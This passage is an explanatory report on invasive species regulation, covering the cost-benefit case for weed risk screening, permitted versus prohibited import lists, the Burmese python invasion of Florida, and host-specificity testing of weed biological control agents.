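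### Why screening can still pay

A wrong rejection costs an importer one product, whereas a wrong acceptance can cost a country decades of damage. Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, built a model to find out whether this difference outweighs all the mistaken rejections. Reduced to a single period, the comparison is:

Net benefit per species = b × s × L − (1 − b) × f × V − C

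Here b is the base rate, s is the share of invaders rejected, and L is the net loss from admitting an invader. The share of harmless species rejected is f, the value of a harmless species to the trade is V, and the cost of an assessment is C. With the figures from the 2% example, and ignoring the small cost of assessment, screening pays if the net loss from admitting an invader is more than 5.4 times the value of a harmless species.

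The model used figures from Australia's ornamental plant trade. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that publicised the results, 1,366 of the 25,360 alien plants introduced to the country had become invasive and caused economic harm, and 70% of those had come in as ornamentals. Invasive ornamentals did just over $2 billion of damage a year, while screening cost about $213,000. O'Donnell (2006) reported in *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study* that imported plants accounted for about $2.5 billion of the trade.

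These totals imply that each invasive ornamental causes about $2.1 million in damage a year. If ornamentals make up the same 70% of all introduced plants, an average one is worth about $140,000 a year to the trade. Admitting an invasive ornamental is therefore about 15 times as costly as rejecting a harmless one, far above the ratio of 5.4 needed to justify screening even at the lower base rate.

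Screening reduces the trade's sales immediately, but an invader may spread for decades before it does much damage, so the result depends on how many years are counted. Keller, Lodge and Finnoff therefore ran the model over periods from 10 to 500 years. Screening paid for itself in just over ten years and saved up to $1.8 billion over 50 years, but a government that plans only five years ahead would see a loss. They deliberately chose low figures for damage and high ones for trade. The damage figure, for example, was mostly the price of herbicide and left out harm to wildlife and the time people spend pulling weeds.

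The assumption that screening catches 90% of invaders is the weaker one, because that figure comes from tests that included many known weeds. In *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017), a statistical model fitted to 4,953 plants caught only 59% of weeds and wrongly flagged 23% of the other plants. Even so, the expected net benefit was $100,000 to $140,000 for each species screened, because an invader cost about 23 times what a plant was worth to the trade. Screening also appears to pay for reptiles and amphibians. A study led by the economist Michael Springborn put the net benefit at about $54,000 to $141,000 per species, according to UC Davis' *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*.

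The American cost ratio also gives a rule for deciding about a single plant. If an invader costs 23 times what an import is worth, officials should refuse any plant with more than about a 4% chance of invading. Refusing a plant can therefore be sensible even when it would most likely be harmless.

Under this rule, the decision is close for plants that the Australian system leaves undecided. Pheloung and two colleagues later converted the system's scores into probabilities, assuming an average base rate of about 5%. A plant with a score of 1 had a 2% chance of being a weed, and a plant with a score of 5 had a 6.4% chance, with a plausible range of zero to 26%. If Australian costs resemble American ones, the break-even point falls inside the undecided range, so more research is most likely to change the decision for plants in that range.

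### Doubts about the tests

The economic argument for screening holds even if screening makes many mistakes, but only if the published accuracy figures are roughly right for new plants. Lonsdale doubts that they are. Researchers often tested a screening system on some of the same species they had used to develop it, with an unnatural share of extreme weeds and harmless plants. Assessors also knew which plants were weeds, which can bias their answers to questions such as whether a plant forms dense thickets. Some tests dropped species with too little published information, although border officials will often have to assess such species.

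Lonsdale describes a fairer test of a screening system, based on medical practice. One team would establish which species in a large group of incoming species had become weeds, and another would score a random sample of the weeds and non-weeds without knowing which were which. The screening system would have to be developed using a different set of species. The obstacle is that some plants spend centuries in a country before they become invasive, so a plant that counts as a correct acceptance today may turn out to be a mistake.

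The system also relies heavily on whether a plant is already a weed somewhere else. In the original test, answers about history and geography had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.50 for reproduction and dispersal and 0.44 for unwelcome traits. The correlation for all 49 questions together was only 0.69. A later analysis found that assessors could drop most of the questions with little loss of accuracy.

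A record as a weed elsewhere is good evidence, but a plant never grown abroad can't have one. Its score depends on the less informative questions about its biology, which the assessor has to answer from its native range. Insects and diseases hold it back there, so it may look much less vigorous than it would in a new country. Giving even more weight to a weed record would not help with such plants, and it would also keep out more harmless and useful ones. An older Australian system that treated the question more strictly also stopped every serious weed in the 370-plant test, but it rejected 26% of the non-weeds and 55% of the useful plants.

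New Zealand's Department of Conservation took a different approach to species without a record. Williams's *Weed risk assessment system for the N.Z. border* describes a method that estimates a plant's likely impact from conservation weeds of a similar form, so a new vine is scored from vines already in the country. The method also considers how long people would take to notice an escaped population and how hard it would be to control. These questions are useful even when nobody can predict whether the plant will spread, because a mistake is less serious if officials can find and reverse it.

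Two assessors can also give the same plant different scores. Hulme (2012), in *Weed risk assessment*, argues that assessors' priorities bias their answers, that impact is hard to measure, and that the results include no measure of uncertainty. In a New Zealand trial of the Australian system, the magazine NZSM reported, the experts who rated the plants disagreed widely, largely because they differed over how useful each plant was. The system was judged against those ratings, so some of its apparent errors may have been the experts' own. The system's questionnaire leaves out usefulness, which removes one source of bias, but assessors can still require different amounts of evidence before they answer "yes". *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* finds that the regional tests differed in how much evidence assessors required and in the proportion of weeds among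 the test species.

The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) has dealt with part of Hulme's complaint about uncertainty. For each plant it assesses, it publishes the probabilities that the plant will be a major invader, a minor invader or not an invader. An official can weigh these against the likely costs, which isn't possible with only a "reject" verdict. The probabilities still need correcting for the base rate, because a model trained on a sample in which weeds are overrepresented will overstate the danger of an ordinary import.

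## Choosing between permitted and prohibited lists, with the pet trade as the test

A risk assessment keeps a species out only if importers have to wait for the result. They must wait under a permitted list, where nobody may import a species until officials have approved it, but not under a prohibited list, where anyone may import a species until officials have banned it.

A permitted list puts the burden of proof on the importer, who has to request approval for a new species, and a species that nobody has studied stays out in the meantime. With a prohibited list, the government has to notice the species, collect evidence of harm and defend a ban while shipments continue. The most convincing evidence of harm is an invasion, so officials who work from a prohibited list often act too late.

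The two lists also create different workloads. A permitted list requires officials to assess every new species proposed for import, and most of these are harmless. With a prohibited list, officials assess only the species they suspect are harmful, but they first have to identify those species among all the ones in trade.

A permitted list costs the trade more than a prohibited list, and it can cost too much. In the earlier screening figures for plants, 2% of new species become invasive, and an invader costs 23 times what an import is worth. Refusing 100 unstudied plants would keep out two invaders, saving the value of 46 imports, but would also keep out 98 harmless plants. Refusing them permanently would therefore lose more than it saves, but refusing them only until someone completes a one-day assessment costs very little. So a permitted list needs officials who decide quickly and a procedure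 that importers can afford.

### How four governments set the default

| | A species not on the list | Who has to act first | Size or pace of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Stays out | Whoever wants it in | At least 41 species added under instruments dated 2023 and 2024 |
| New Zealand | Stays out if it is new to the country | Whoever wants it in | No list, only a cut-off date |
| United States | May enter, unless another law bars it | The government | Eight giant snakes since 2012, 201 salamanders in a single 2016 rule |
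| European Union | May enter, unless another law bars it | The government | 114 species |

The Australian Government's *List of Specimens taken to be Suitable for Live Import* (2026) names the species that people may import without a permit under the country's main environmental law. Officials must also assess a listed animal's biosecurity risk before it can enter, according to the *Australian List of Threat Categories of Non-indigenous Vertebrates* (2025) from the EIC, a committee of government specialists.

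Australia's environment minister adds species to the permitted list after considering a report on them. The Australian Government's *List of Specimens taken to be Suitable for Live Import Amendment* (2023) admitted 14 species of dung beetle. Other instruments from the same two-year period admitted 23 rainbowfish, three other aquarium fish and a Madagascan gecko, so a permitted list evidently doesn't have to keep new species out of trade.

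New Zealand doesn't use a list. The Environment Guide's *Types of Approval* explains that nobody may import, develop, field test or release a "new organism" without an approval. A ministerial briefing, the New Zealand Government's *Joint ministers meeting on gene technology regulator*, describes the rule as covering any organism not present in the country before 1998. The cutoff is 29 July 1998, when the New Zealand Government's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act (New Organisms) Commencement Order 1998* (1998) brought the rule into force. Regulators can approve a full release, a release with conditions or an import into containment. The cutoff is clear, but it doesn't depend on how harmful an organism is. A garden plant that was already in New Zealand before that date isn't "new", even if it later invades.

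The United States uses a prohibited list for animals. Under the "injurious wildlife" provisions of the Lacey Act of 1900, the Fish and Wildlife Service can ban imports of animals that harm people, farming, forestry or native wildlife. The Service can start a listing itself or in response to a petition. It may ask the public for information, then publishes a proposed rule and a final one. The law sets no deadline, according to a Service fact sheet. An individual who breaks the ban risks six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. Each state decides whether its residents may keep the animal.

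The American list has a poor record against species that have already established. Congress banned imports of starlings and English sparrows in 1900, but both kept multiplying and Congress took them off the list in 1960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Injurious Species Listings Under the Lacey Act*. The zebra mussel was listed in 1990, apparently without any effect on its spread. Jewell and Fuller (2021), in *The unsung success of injurious wildlife listing under the Lacey Act*, reply that critics dwell on such failures, and that a fair test should separate species listed before they established from those listed afterwards. That distinction is sensible, but the list isn't necessarily the reason a listed species stays away, because most species would have failed to invade without it. To show that bans work, researchers would need to compare listed species with similar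 animals that people continued to import.

The European Union's list, under Regulation 1143/2014, is also a prohibited list, but it covers plants and restricts much more of what people do at home. ERA's *List of invasive alien species of Union concern*, a page from Malta's environment regulator, explains that listing restricts keeping, breeding, growing, selling and releasing a species as well as importing it. The European Commission proposes species that have been through a risk assessment. A scientific forum advises on them and a committee of member states votes, according to Nuijten (2026) in *Invasive alien species in the Danube Region*.

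The latest update, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1422* (2025), took effect on 7 August 2025. It added 26 species, bringing the total to 114 (49 plants and 65 animals), according to *Further update of the list of invasive alien species* (2025), a notice from BAES, Austria's food safety office. Member states had approved the update less than seven weeks earlier, on 20 June, according to *EU Invasive Alien Species (IAS) Committee Approves Update to List* (2025) from NPWS, the Irish parks service. The final steps are therefore quick, but the Commission has added species only in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2025, so a species that narrowly misses one round may wait three years for the next.

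### The Burmese python in Florida

Burmese pythons became popular pets in the United States in the 1970s. *Burmese pythons in Florida* (Guzy, Falk and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 280,000 imports between the late 1970s and 2011, based on records kept under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Smuggling makes these records unreliable. Americans were also breeding the snakes. In 1993 the country exported 591 and imported only 139, so an import ban by then would not have ended the supply.

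Nobody recorded the release that founded the wild population. Researchers who studied capture records and models of population growth concluded that it most likely began with a small number of pets released before 1985 near Flamingo, at the southern end of Everglades National Park. A popular explanation is that Hurricane Andrew freed large numbers from breeders' and importers' premises in 1992, but they found that the places and dates of captures didn't fit an escape from those premises. They also found that a population starting after 1990 would have needed 100 to 1,000 founders, or implausibly good survival among young snakes. The wild snakes' low genetic diversity is consistent with a few founders, closely related founders, or both.

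Pythons may have been released separately in southwestern Florida. Some caught there between 2012 and 2018 had a maze-like pattern that breeders introduced to the pet trade in 1989, and nobody has recorded that pattern in the southeast.

Biologists took a long time to recognise the invasion. A car killed an adult python on the park's northern boundary in 1979. The first two records inside the park, an adult and a hatchling, date from December 1995, and observers reported only 11 pythons there between 1995 and 2000. Officials assumed that each one was an isolated escape until 2000, when biologists concluded that the snakes were breeding, because people had found pythons of several sizes in several places over several years.

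The snakes are also very hard to see. In one trial, researchers put ten radio-tagged pythons in a 31-by-25-metre outdoor enclosure. Searchers on foot had less than a 1% chance of spotting any given snake.

The South Florida Water Management District, which manages much of the Everglades, petitioned for a federal listing in 2006. The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission (FWC) began requiring owners to hold a licence in 2008 and tightened its rules in 2010. The federal listing came only in January 2012, more than five years after the petition and about 12 years after biologists recognised the population. Commercial imports stopped that March. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service listed three other giant constrictors at the same time and four more in 2015 as a precaution against a repeat, according to its *Injurious list curbs spread of harmful wildlife and diseases they can transmit*.

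### The 2017 ruling on transport between states

The Service had long interpreted the Lacey Act as banning both imports of listed animals and their transport between states. The United States Association of Reptile Keepers (USARK), which represents reptile breeders, dealers and hobbyists, challenged this in court in 2013. The dispute was over a clause that forbids "any shipment between the continental United States, the District of Columbia, Hawaii", Puerto Rico and US possessions. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2017), held that the clause covers only shipments between the places named, with the 49 continental states counting as one place.

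Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Implementation of the D.C. Circuit Court Decision*, the injurious wildlife provisions allow a dealer to drive a listed snake from Georgia to California but not from Maryland to Virginia through Washington, D.C. The Service expects the ruling to significantly reduce its power to stop listed species from spreading within the mainland. It cannot fix this by changing its regulations because the limit is in the statute.

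State law fills part of the gap. Another part of the Lacey Act makes it a federal offence to trade across state lines in wildlife possessed or sold in breach of state law. Florida made its law much stricter in February 2021, when the FWC approved new rules on 16 high-risk reptiles, including the Burmese python, according to the National Invasive Species Information Center's *Burmese Python*. Only people engaged in research, public exhibition or python control may now possess a Burmese python, so sending one to a hobbyist in Florida may still break federal law. The provision does not help states that have no such rules.

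Restrictions on owners can't stop pythons that are already breeding in the wild. *Non‐Native Herpetofauna Continue to Proliferate in the World's Most Invaded Herpetofauna Community* reports that researchers first detected the species at their survey sites in 2022, the year after Florida's strictest rules. In November 2026, Galo reported in *Invasive Burmese pythons push farther north into Florida* that experts warned the snakes were still moving north.

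### What happened to the mammals

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Severe mammal declines coincide with proliferation of invasive Burmese pythons* (Dorcas, Willson and colleagues, 2012). Researchers drove through Everglades National Park after sunset once a week from February 1996 to January 1997, before pythons were common, and counted live and dead mammals over 6,599 km and 51 nights. They surveyed the same roads again between 2003 and 2011, covering 56,971 km over 313 nights.

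Sightings per kilometre fell by 99.3% for raccoons, 98.9% for opossums, 94.1% for white-tailed deer and 87.5% for bobcats. The later surveys found no rabbits or foxes. At the original rate of 2.8 raccoons per 100 km, researchers would have counted about 1,600 in the second period. The reported decline implies they counted about 11.

A before-and-after comparison can't show what caused a decline, so Dorcas and colleagues also surveyed other places. At four sites that pythons had reached recently, raccoon sightings were 89% below the park's earlier rate and opossum sightings 44% below it. At two sites beyond the snakes' established range, both animals were about as common as they had once been in the park. We would expect this pattern if pythons were responsible.

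The comparison has weak points. The "before" period covered a single year, and the researchers had no counts from the other sites before pythons spread. The evidence from beyond the pythons' range came from only 817 km of driving over ten nights, and another team did the driving on nine of them. Deer were scarce at all the recently surveyed sites, with or without pythons, so something else may have reduced their numbers. Road sightings also measure animal numbers only indirectly. The Ecological Society of America's *In Ecology News* criticised an animal welfare group for treating the sightings as population counts, though it considered the results good preliminary data.

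In an experiment published in 2015, researchers fitted marsh rabbits with tracking collars and released them in the park and at control sites without pythons. The rabbits in the park survived long enough to breed, but pythons began eating many more of them when the weather warmed. Within 11 months, pythons accounted for 77% of the rabbit deaths there. At the control sites, mammals were the main predators. Bob Reed, who worked on both studies, told the US Geological Survey that the experiment made the direct link that the 2012 work had not.

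Guzy and colleagues describe later surveys that strengthened the case. The chance of finding marsh rabbits in suitable habitat rose from zero at the centre of the invasion to nearly 100% about 150 km away. Differences in water flow, contamination and habitat quality did not explain the pattern. Of 14 mammal species surveyed at 113 sites across the Everglades, all but the coyote did worse where pythons had lived longer. Between 2014 and 2019, mammals showed little sign of recovery in the area that pythons had occupied longest. The only species to become more widespread there was the black rat, which is also not native.

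The pythons also brought an Asian lung parasite, which has infected at least 14 species of native snake. Researchers have found infected native snakes more than 350 km north of the northernmost infected python, so this pet now causes harm well beyond where it lives.

### Removing pythons from the wild

Hunters, contractors and volunteers removed almost 28,000 wild pythons between 2000 and August 2026, according to FWC (2026). State contractors had caught more than 19,000 of them since 2017. One state programme caught 1,022 pythons between May and July 2025, up from 343 in the same months of 2024, according to FWC (2025). The programme had brought in a private company, Inversa, and hunters' pay had risen by 60%.

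These totals don't show whether the population is shrinking, because no one has a reliable estimate of its size. More captures may mean more snakes or better-paid hunters. About two thirds of the measured pythons that contractors had caught by the end of 2021 were shorter than two metres, roughly the length at which they mature. Most hunters search from roads, and about 97% of the park's land is more than a kilometre from a road.

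Adult pythons far from roads are expensive to catch. A two-year programme of road and levee searches cost about $298 per python. Fitting adults with radio transmitters and following them to their mates in the breeding season finds large females, but costs from $1,800 to about $11,000 for each additional snake. In southwestern Florida, where access is easier, a conservation group removed a record four tons of pythons in the season that ended in April 2026 (Miami Herald, 2026). University of Florida researchers now propose weighting each capture by how much the snake would have contributed to population growth, according to *Removing the biggest female we've ever caught* (2026). This would measure progress better than a count of snakes, but it wouldn't show how many remain.

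### Control after the sale

Once a dealer has sold a pet, prevention depends on the owner, and even very responsible owners may not be enough. If dealers sell 100,000 snakes and 99.9% of buyers never lose or release one, 100 snakes still end up outdoors. Florida's population probably began with a small number of snakes.

Permits reduce the number of owners and let officials set conditions. Someone who imports a listed animal under a US permit must keep it and its offspring in double escape-proof containment, report any escape and get permission before moving it. These conditions address the right risks, but they cover only the few zoos, scientists and educators who qualify. Florida's licences for ordinary owners don't test whether licensing prevents an invasion, because they began eight years after biologists recognised the wild population.

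A microchip under the skin identifies the owner of a found animal. It could discourage dumping, and it would help biologists, who struggle to tell wild pythons from recent escapes at the edge of the range. But a chip is useful only if someone catches the snake, which seldom happens, and if the owner registered the chip. The evidence that chips help trace animals is therefore better than the evidence that they prevent releases.

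Surrender days give owners an alternative to dumping a pet that has grown too large. The FWC's *Regulatory Status* says that its surrender programme helps reduce releases. This is plausible, but a count of surrendered animals doesn't show how many the owners would otherwise have released, since some would have sold or kept them. Comparing new sightings of escaped pets in counties with and without surrender days would be more informative.

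Public campaigns have the same problem. The Florida Python Challenge, an annual hunting contest, is partly meant to raise awareness of invasive species. In 2026 it attracted 907 people, who caught 280 pythons in ten days. Those figures don't show whether snake owners have become less likely to release their pets.

Controls may achieve little once a garden plant has been sold. The EU added Japanese knotweed to its list of invasive alien species only in 2025. A ban on sales may prevent new plantings, but knotweed has had well over a century to spread from the old ones. The same update added *Crassula helmsii*, a pond and aquarium plant that can regrow from small fragments, according to neobiota.lu's *Update of the list of IAS of Union concern* (2025).

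The EU has also delayed some bans. According to the European Environment Agency, the listing of oriental bittersweet, an ornamental climber, takes effect on 2 August 2027, five years after the update that included it. *Update of the list of invasive alien species of Union concern*, from the European plant health organisation EPPO, reports another five-year transition in the 2025 update. Nurseries need time to sell or replace their stock, but a climber sold during those years may grow in a garden for decades.

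### The trade's objections, and what buyers do after a ban

USARK's main complaint is about legal authority. In *More on the Lawsuit* (2017), the association described the ban on transport between states as years of "regulatory overreach", and the appeals court agreed that the Service had exceeded the statute. The court did not decide whether such a ban would be good policy.

The trade has a stronger argument about geography. A tropical snake that could establish itself in southern Florida would not survive a Minnesota winter, so a national ban restricts many owners whose pets pose little danger to their own state. A lower court took some account of this in 2015, when an earlier order in the USARK case let the association's members move reticulated pythons and green anacondas between mainland states, except into Florida or Texas. But pets move with their owners, and without border checks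 between states, a Florida buyer can collect a snake in Georgia.

Regulators have a different worry, that banning one species will lead buyers to another that is just as dangerous. The python import records don't show whether a ban increases demand for other species. They do show that American importers turned to Vietnam when Thailand began to enforce protection of its declining wild pythons. Vietnam supplied 96% of the Burmese pythons they bought from 1994 to 2011, so the importers had changed their source but not the species.

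The federal listings could be used to test whether buyers switch to legal species when others are banned. The Service banned imports of four giant snakes in 2012 but left reticulated pythons and green anacondas legal until 2015. If buyers switched, imports of those two should have risen in between, relative to imports of unrelated reptiles. The comparison would also have to include sales by American breeders, which customs records don't cover.

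Substitution is sometimes harmless. If a buyer replaces a python with a small lizard that could not survive outdoors, the ban has served its purpose. The danger is that buyers may switch to another species that nobody has assessed, which a prohibited list allows until officials add that species. Under a permitted list, the dealer would need approval for the replacement too.

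## Testing biological control agents before they are released

Biological control means suppressing a pest by releasing one of its natural enemies, usually from the pest's native range. It belongs to the "release" category of pathways because, unlike an imported pet, the natural enemy is meant to breed and spread in the wild. A regulator's decision to allow a release is usually irreversible, since nobody can recall a species that has established. Most of the evidence concerns insects released against weeds, and the main question is which other plants they will eat.

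The international standard is ISPM 3, the IPPC's *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2017), which dates from 1995 and took its present form in 2005. It treats the agent as a potential pest, so the plant health authority should complete a risk analysis before import or, at the latest, before release. The importer identifies the target and the agent, lists the agent's confirmed hosts and describes possible dangers to other species.

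Researchers can import a poorly known insect for study if it goes straight into a secure quarantine station with an emergency plan for escapes. The standard advises rearing wild-caught insects there for at least one generation to help remove any parasites and diseases. Authorities should also keep reference specimens and record the place, date and size of each release. The standard is weaker on what happens after a release, stating only that authorities "may" monitor it. Each country decides how much risk to accept.

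### Choosing which plants to test

Researchers can't test every plant that an insect released against a weed might meet. In 1974 the entomologist A. J. Wapshere proposed starting with the weed's closest relatives and working outwards through its genus, its family and more distant groups. Specialised insects recognise their hosts by traits that related plants tend to share, so close relatives are most at risk. Researchers usually add crops and other valued plants. *Field Assessment of the Host Range of Aculus mosoniensis* reports tests of a mite that attacks tree of heaven, whose family has no other members in Europe. The researchers instead tested 14 species, including plants from the same order and economically valuable and ecologically similar species.

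The field record supports Wapshere's method. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) collects 132 cases worldwide in which a released agent attacked a plant other than its target weed. In 76% of them, that plant was in the same family as the weed.

### What each kind of test can show

In a no-choice test, researchers confine a candidate insect with a single plant species. If the insect can't complete its life cycle on that plant, the plant is very probably safe. Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues reviewed the evidence from such tests in *Successes We May Not Have Had* (2014) and knew of no agent that had attacked plants outside the host range the tests established.

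A no-choice test in which the insect survives is harder to interpret. In the wild, an insect finds its host by sight and smell and can leave a plant that doesn't suit it. It may also never meet the test plant, which may grow in another habitat or flower in another season. In a cage, the insect is confined with the plant, so laboratory tests often overstate the range of plants it will use in the wild.

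A choice test offers the insect the weed and other plants together. It shows which plant the insect prefers, but not what it will do when the weed is scarce or out of season. An open-field test also lets the insects fly away, which makes it the most realistic of the three. Researchers usually run open-field tests in the agent's native range, where plants from the invaded country may be hard to obtain or flower at the wrong time. Some researchers remove the weed partway through to see whether the insects leave or move onto neighbouring plants.

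*Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana* shows how much results can differ between kinds of test. In no-choice tests of this moth, a candidate for controlling oxeye daisy, larvae developed at least partly on 11 of 74 other plant species. When researchers also tested ten of the 11 in cages and in the open field, the moths laid eggs on five in the cages but on only two in the field, both ornamental relatives of the weed.

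The reliability of a "no attack" result also depends on how many plants the researchers tested. If each plant's risk is independent, as in the simple formula for arrivals, then at a true attack rate of 1%, all 300 plants in a test would escape attack about 5% of the time. With only 20 plants, researchers would miss an attack rate of 14% equally often.

### How test results become a decision

In the United States, researchers who want to release an agent petition APHIS, the plant health agency. A Technical Advisory Group representing 17 agencies, countries and other organisations reviews the petition and makes a non-binding recommendation. If the petition goes forward, APHIS consults tribal nations, and the Fish and Wildlife Service considers threatened and endangered species. APHIS then writes an environmental assessment and can issue permits if it finds no significant impact. Hinz and colleagues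 explain that APHIS must refuse if it has cause to believe the agent poses a risk to farming or to a listed species.

New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority, which decides on releases under the country's law on new organisms, considers benefits as well as harms. It grades risks on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "massive", according to Suckling and Sforza (2014). Their paper, *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, adapts the scale to grade past releases. In this version, "minor" harm includes seasonal feeding on fewer than half the plants, which then recover. Harm is "moderate" once the insect sustains itself on the plant and reduces reproduction across the plant's population.

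In one example of the American procedure, researchers proposed releasing a South American leaf beetle, *Gratiana boliviana*, to control tropical soda apple, a weed of Florida pastures. Eggplant belongs to the same genus as the weed, so the decision depended on whether the beetle would attack eggplant too.

| Test | Plants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, in quarantine | 123 species in 35 families | Adults fed on four other species and laid eggs on two, with an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on eggplant |
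| No-choice with larvae, Florida | 21 other species | No larvae developed |
| No-choice with larvae, Argentina | Eggplant | A few larvae became adults |
| Field survey, South America, 1997–2000 | 30 unsprayed eggplant fields | No beetles |
| Open field, Argentina, 2000 | Two eggplant varieties | No feeding, eggs or development |

Because larvae had matured on eggplant in Argentina, researchers carried out the field survey and the open-field test. Both suggested that the beetle would not attack the crop, and researchers released the beetle in Florida in 2003. Within two years, the weed's cover fell from 80–90% to 5–10%. The beetle has spread across the state, and Hinz and colleagues found no reports of damage to eggplant.

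### The record of past releases

Two global reviews counted how often biological control agents for weeds have attacked other plants. Their totals differ partly because the later review used more unpublished reports and included brief damage during outbreaks.

| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents released | 512, up to 2012 | 457, up to 2008 |
| Agents recorded attacking other plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
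| Agents harming, or able to harm, whole plant populations | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%), plus the cactus moth |

Both reviews conclude that serious harm is rare, but their percentages somewhat understate the risk. They include agents that never established and so had no chance to do harm. About 36% of the agents released in New Zealand failed to establish. If the same share failed worldwide, the four harmful agents in the first review would be about 1.2% of those that established. The percentages also leave out how many plant species each agent can affect. Suckling and Sforza thought that one weevil was likely to attack about 28 native thistles and one moth about 87 native cacti.

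Many attacks on plants other than the agents' targets probably go unrecorded. New Zealand has some of the most thorough surveys, yet they cover only 33 of the 50 agents released there. Eight agents are known to attack other plants, which is 16% of those released but 24% of those surveyed. Serious damage would be easier to notice, so the count of agents that cause it is probably more reliable than the count of all attacks.

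Of the agents first released before 1961, 12% went on to sustain themselves on a non-target plant, compared with 1% of those first released between 1991 and 2008. Part of this drop may be because recent agents have had less time to spread. According to an EPPO summary of releases up to 2012, 65.7% of the targeted weeds came under some degree of control.

### Harm that officials could have expected

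Hinz and colleagues classed 70 of their 132 cases as predictable from information available before release. In these cases, officials either knowingly accepted the harm or underestimated it.

The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* was released in the United States in the late 1960s to control invasive thistles. Surveys in Europe had already shown that it developed on several kinds of thistle. Researchers tested only one native American species from the group now at risk, and only to see whether adults would feed on it. Officials did not require more tests because they were mainly concerned about crops and gave native thistles little weight. The weevil's larvae eat thistle seeds, and the native Platte thistle has since declined. Population models predict that the weevil will also bring Pitcher's thistle, a federally threatened species, closer to extinction.

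Better host tests would have revealed the danger, but not necessarily how much damage the weevil would do. Arnett and Louda (2002) found that the weevil still grew faster and larger on musk thistle, one of its targets, than on Platte thistle, so a change in its host preferences couldn't explain the damage. They concluded that predicting how much harm an agent will do requires ecological information as well as host tests.

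The mistake with the cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* was failing to consider where it would spread. The moth was famous for clearing alien prickly pears in Australia, and in 1957 it was introduced to Caribbean islands to attack native prickly pears, which people there considered weeds. It later reached Florida, either by itself or on nursery plants, and now threatens the state's native cacti, including the critically endangered *Opuntia spinosissima*. Host tests would only have confirmed that the moth eats prickly pears, which was the reason for releasing it. ISPM 3 now encourages authorities to tell neighbouring countries about a planned release that may affect them, but it gives those countries no veto.

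### Harm that the tests missed

In 58 of the 62 cases that Hinz and colleagues classed as unpredicted, nobody had tested the plant that the agent went on to attack. Only four involved a plant that had passed its tests:

- In India, a leaf beetle released against parthenium weed fed on sunflowers, because the weed's pollen had blown onto their leaves.
- In New Zealand, a seed beetle released against broom also bred on tree lucerne, a fodder crop. Researchers had tested that plant only alongside broom, and only twice.
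- Also in New Zealand, a moth released against gorse attacked other alien plants. Researchers had tested moths from Britain, but the released population included descendants of Portuguese moths.
- In South Africa, a gall wasp released against one alien wattle briefly attacked another, which people grow commercially, when the wasp was extremely abundant.

None of these caused serious lasting harm, and each has a practical remedy, such as running no-choice tests as well as choice tests or releasing only the population that researchers tested.

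But the count of four makes the tests look more reliable than they were. Canadian researchers tested another thistle weevil, *Larinus carlinae*, on five native thistles and judged it unlikely to attack native species. After its release in 1990, people found it on several native thistles, including Pitcher's. A regulator relying on the Canadian tests would not have expected this, but the review classes it as predictable, with only the extent unforeseen, because European field records had shown that the weevil used a wide range of thistles.

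Australian sugar researchers released cane toads from Hawaii in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles that damaged the cane, but nobody ran feeding trials first. The toads failed to control the beetles and spread across northern Australia. A feeding trial would have quickly shown that they eat almost any small animal. But their worst effect has been to poison native predators that eat them, such as quolls and monitor lizards. To detect that risk, researchers would also have had to test whether the toads harmed their likely predators.

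### Are regulators too strict?

Hinz and colleagues argue that American regulators rely too heavily on no-choice tests and so reject safe agents. They describe five successful introductions, including *Gratiana boliviana*, and conclude that APHIS would probably approve none of them today. APHIS's advisers declined to recommend a close relative, *Gratiana graminea*, although that beetle laid an average of 86 eggs on the weed and 0.1 on eggplant, and its larvae couldn't develop on eggplant.

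New Zealand may have become just as cautious. Leaf beetles controlled St John's wort there, and one of the species helped reduce California's infestations from 800,000 hectares to less than 1% of that area. A New Zealand review found that the country would not approve the beetles today, even though it has no evidence that they have harmed populations of the weed's native relatives.

The harm from refusing to release an agent grows as the weed spreads. Yellow starthistle infests about eight million hectares of the western United States and Canada. The advisory group recommended releasing the weevil *Ceratapion basicorne* against it, but APHIS refused because the weevil could develop on safflower in no-choice tests. In five open-field experiments, the weevil did not attack safflower. APHIS reversed its refusal in *Field Release of Ceratapion basicorne* (2019), more than ten years after it first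 invited public comment.

Testing and review of the garlic mustard weevil also took a long time. In *Finding the Ideal Predator for Garlic Mustard* (2008), the Weed Science Society of America expected the weevil's release "soon". Researchers submitted a petition summarising 18 years of tests in June 2016, according to LCCMR's *M.L. 2013 Project Abstract*, a report on a Minnesota research grant. The advisory group recommended release, but further questions led to tests on three federally listed species. APHIS has now found that the release would have no significant impact. These two cases are better evidence of delay than of permanent rejection.

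The argument for strict testing is that officials can't undo a release, whereas they can later approve an agent they first refused. They also can't count on a political boundary to contain a released agent. California at first refused to allow a weevil that attacks toadflax, because of concern for native plants, but the weevil later turned up in northern California, most likely from Oregon.

The good safety record doesn't prove that regulators could safely relax the rules. Hinz and colleagues acknowledge that stricter rules may be part of the reason attacks on other plants have become rarer. The researchers chose the five success stories because they had turned out well, so these cases show that the current approach would have blocked some good agents, but not how many harmful ones it keeps out.

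Better evidence could reduce false alarms without lowering safety standards. Hinz and colleagues want regulators to give more weight to field behaviour, compare risks with benefits and make monitoring a condition of each permit. deJonge, Jones and colleagues (2020) propose calibrating the cage tests. They were assessing a European beetle proposed for controlling swallow-wort, an invasive vine. The beetle had raised concern because it fed on North American milkweeds in no-choice tests. They compared what a closely related native beetle eats in the laboratory with what it eats in the wild, to help judge how much the cage results overstate the danger.

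## Treating wood packaging: the ISPM 15 standard and its measured effect

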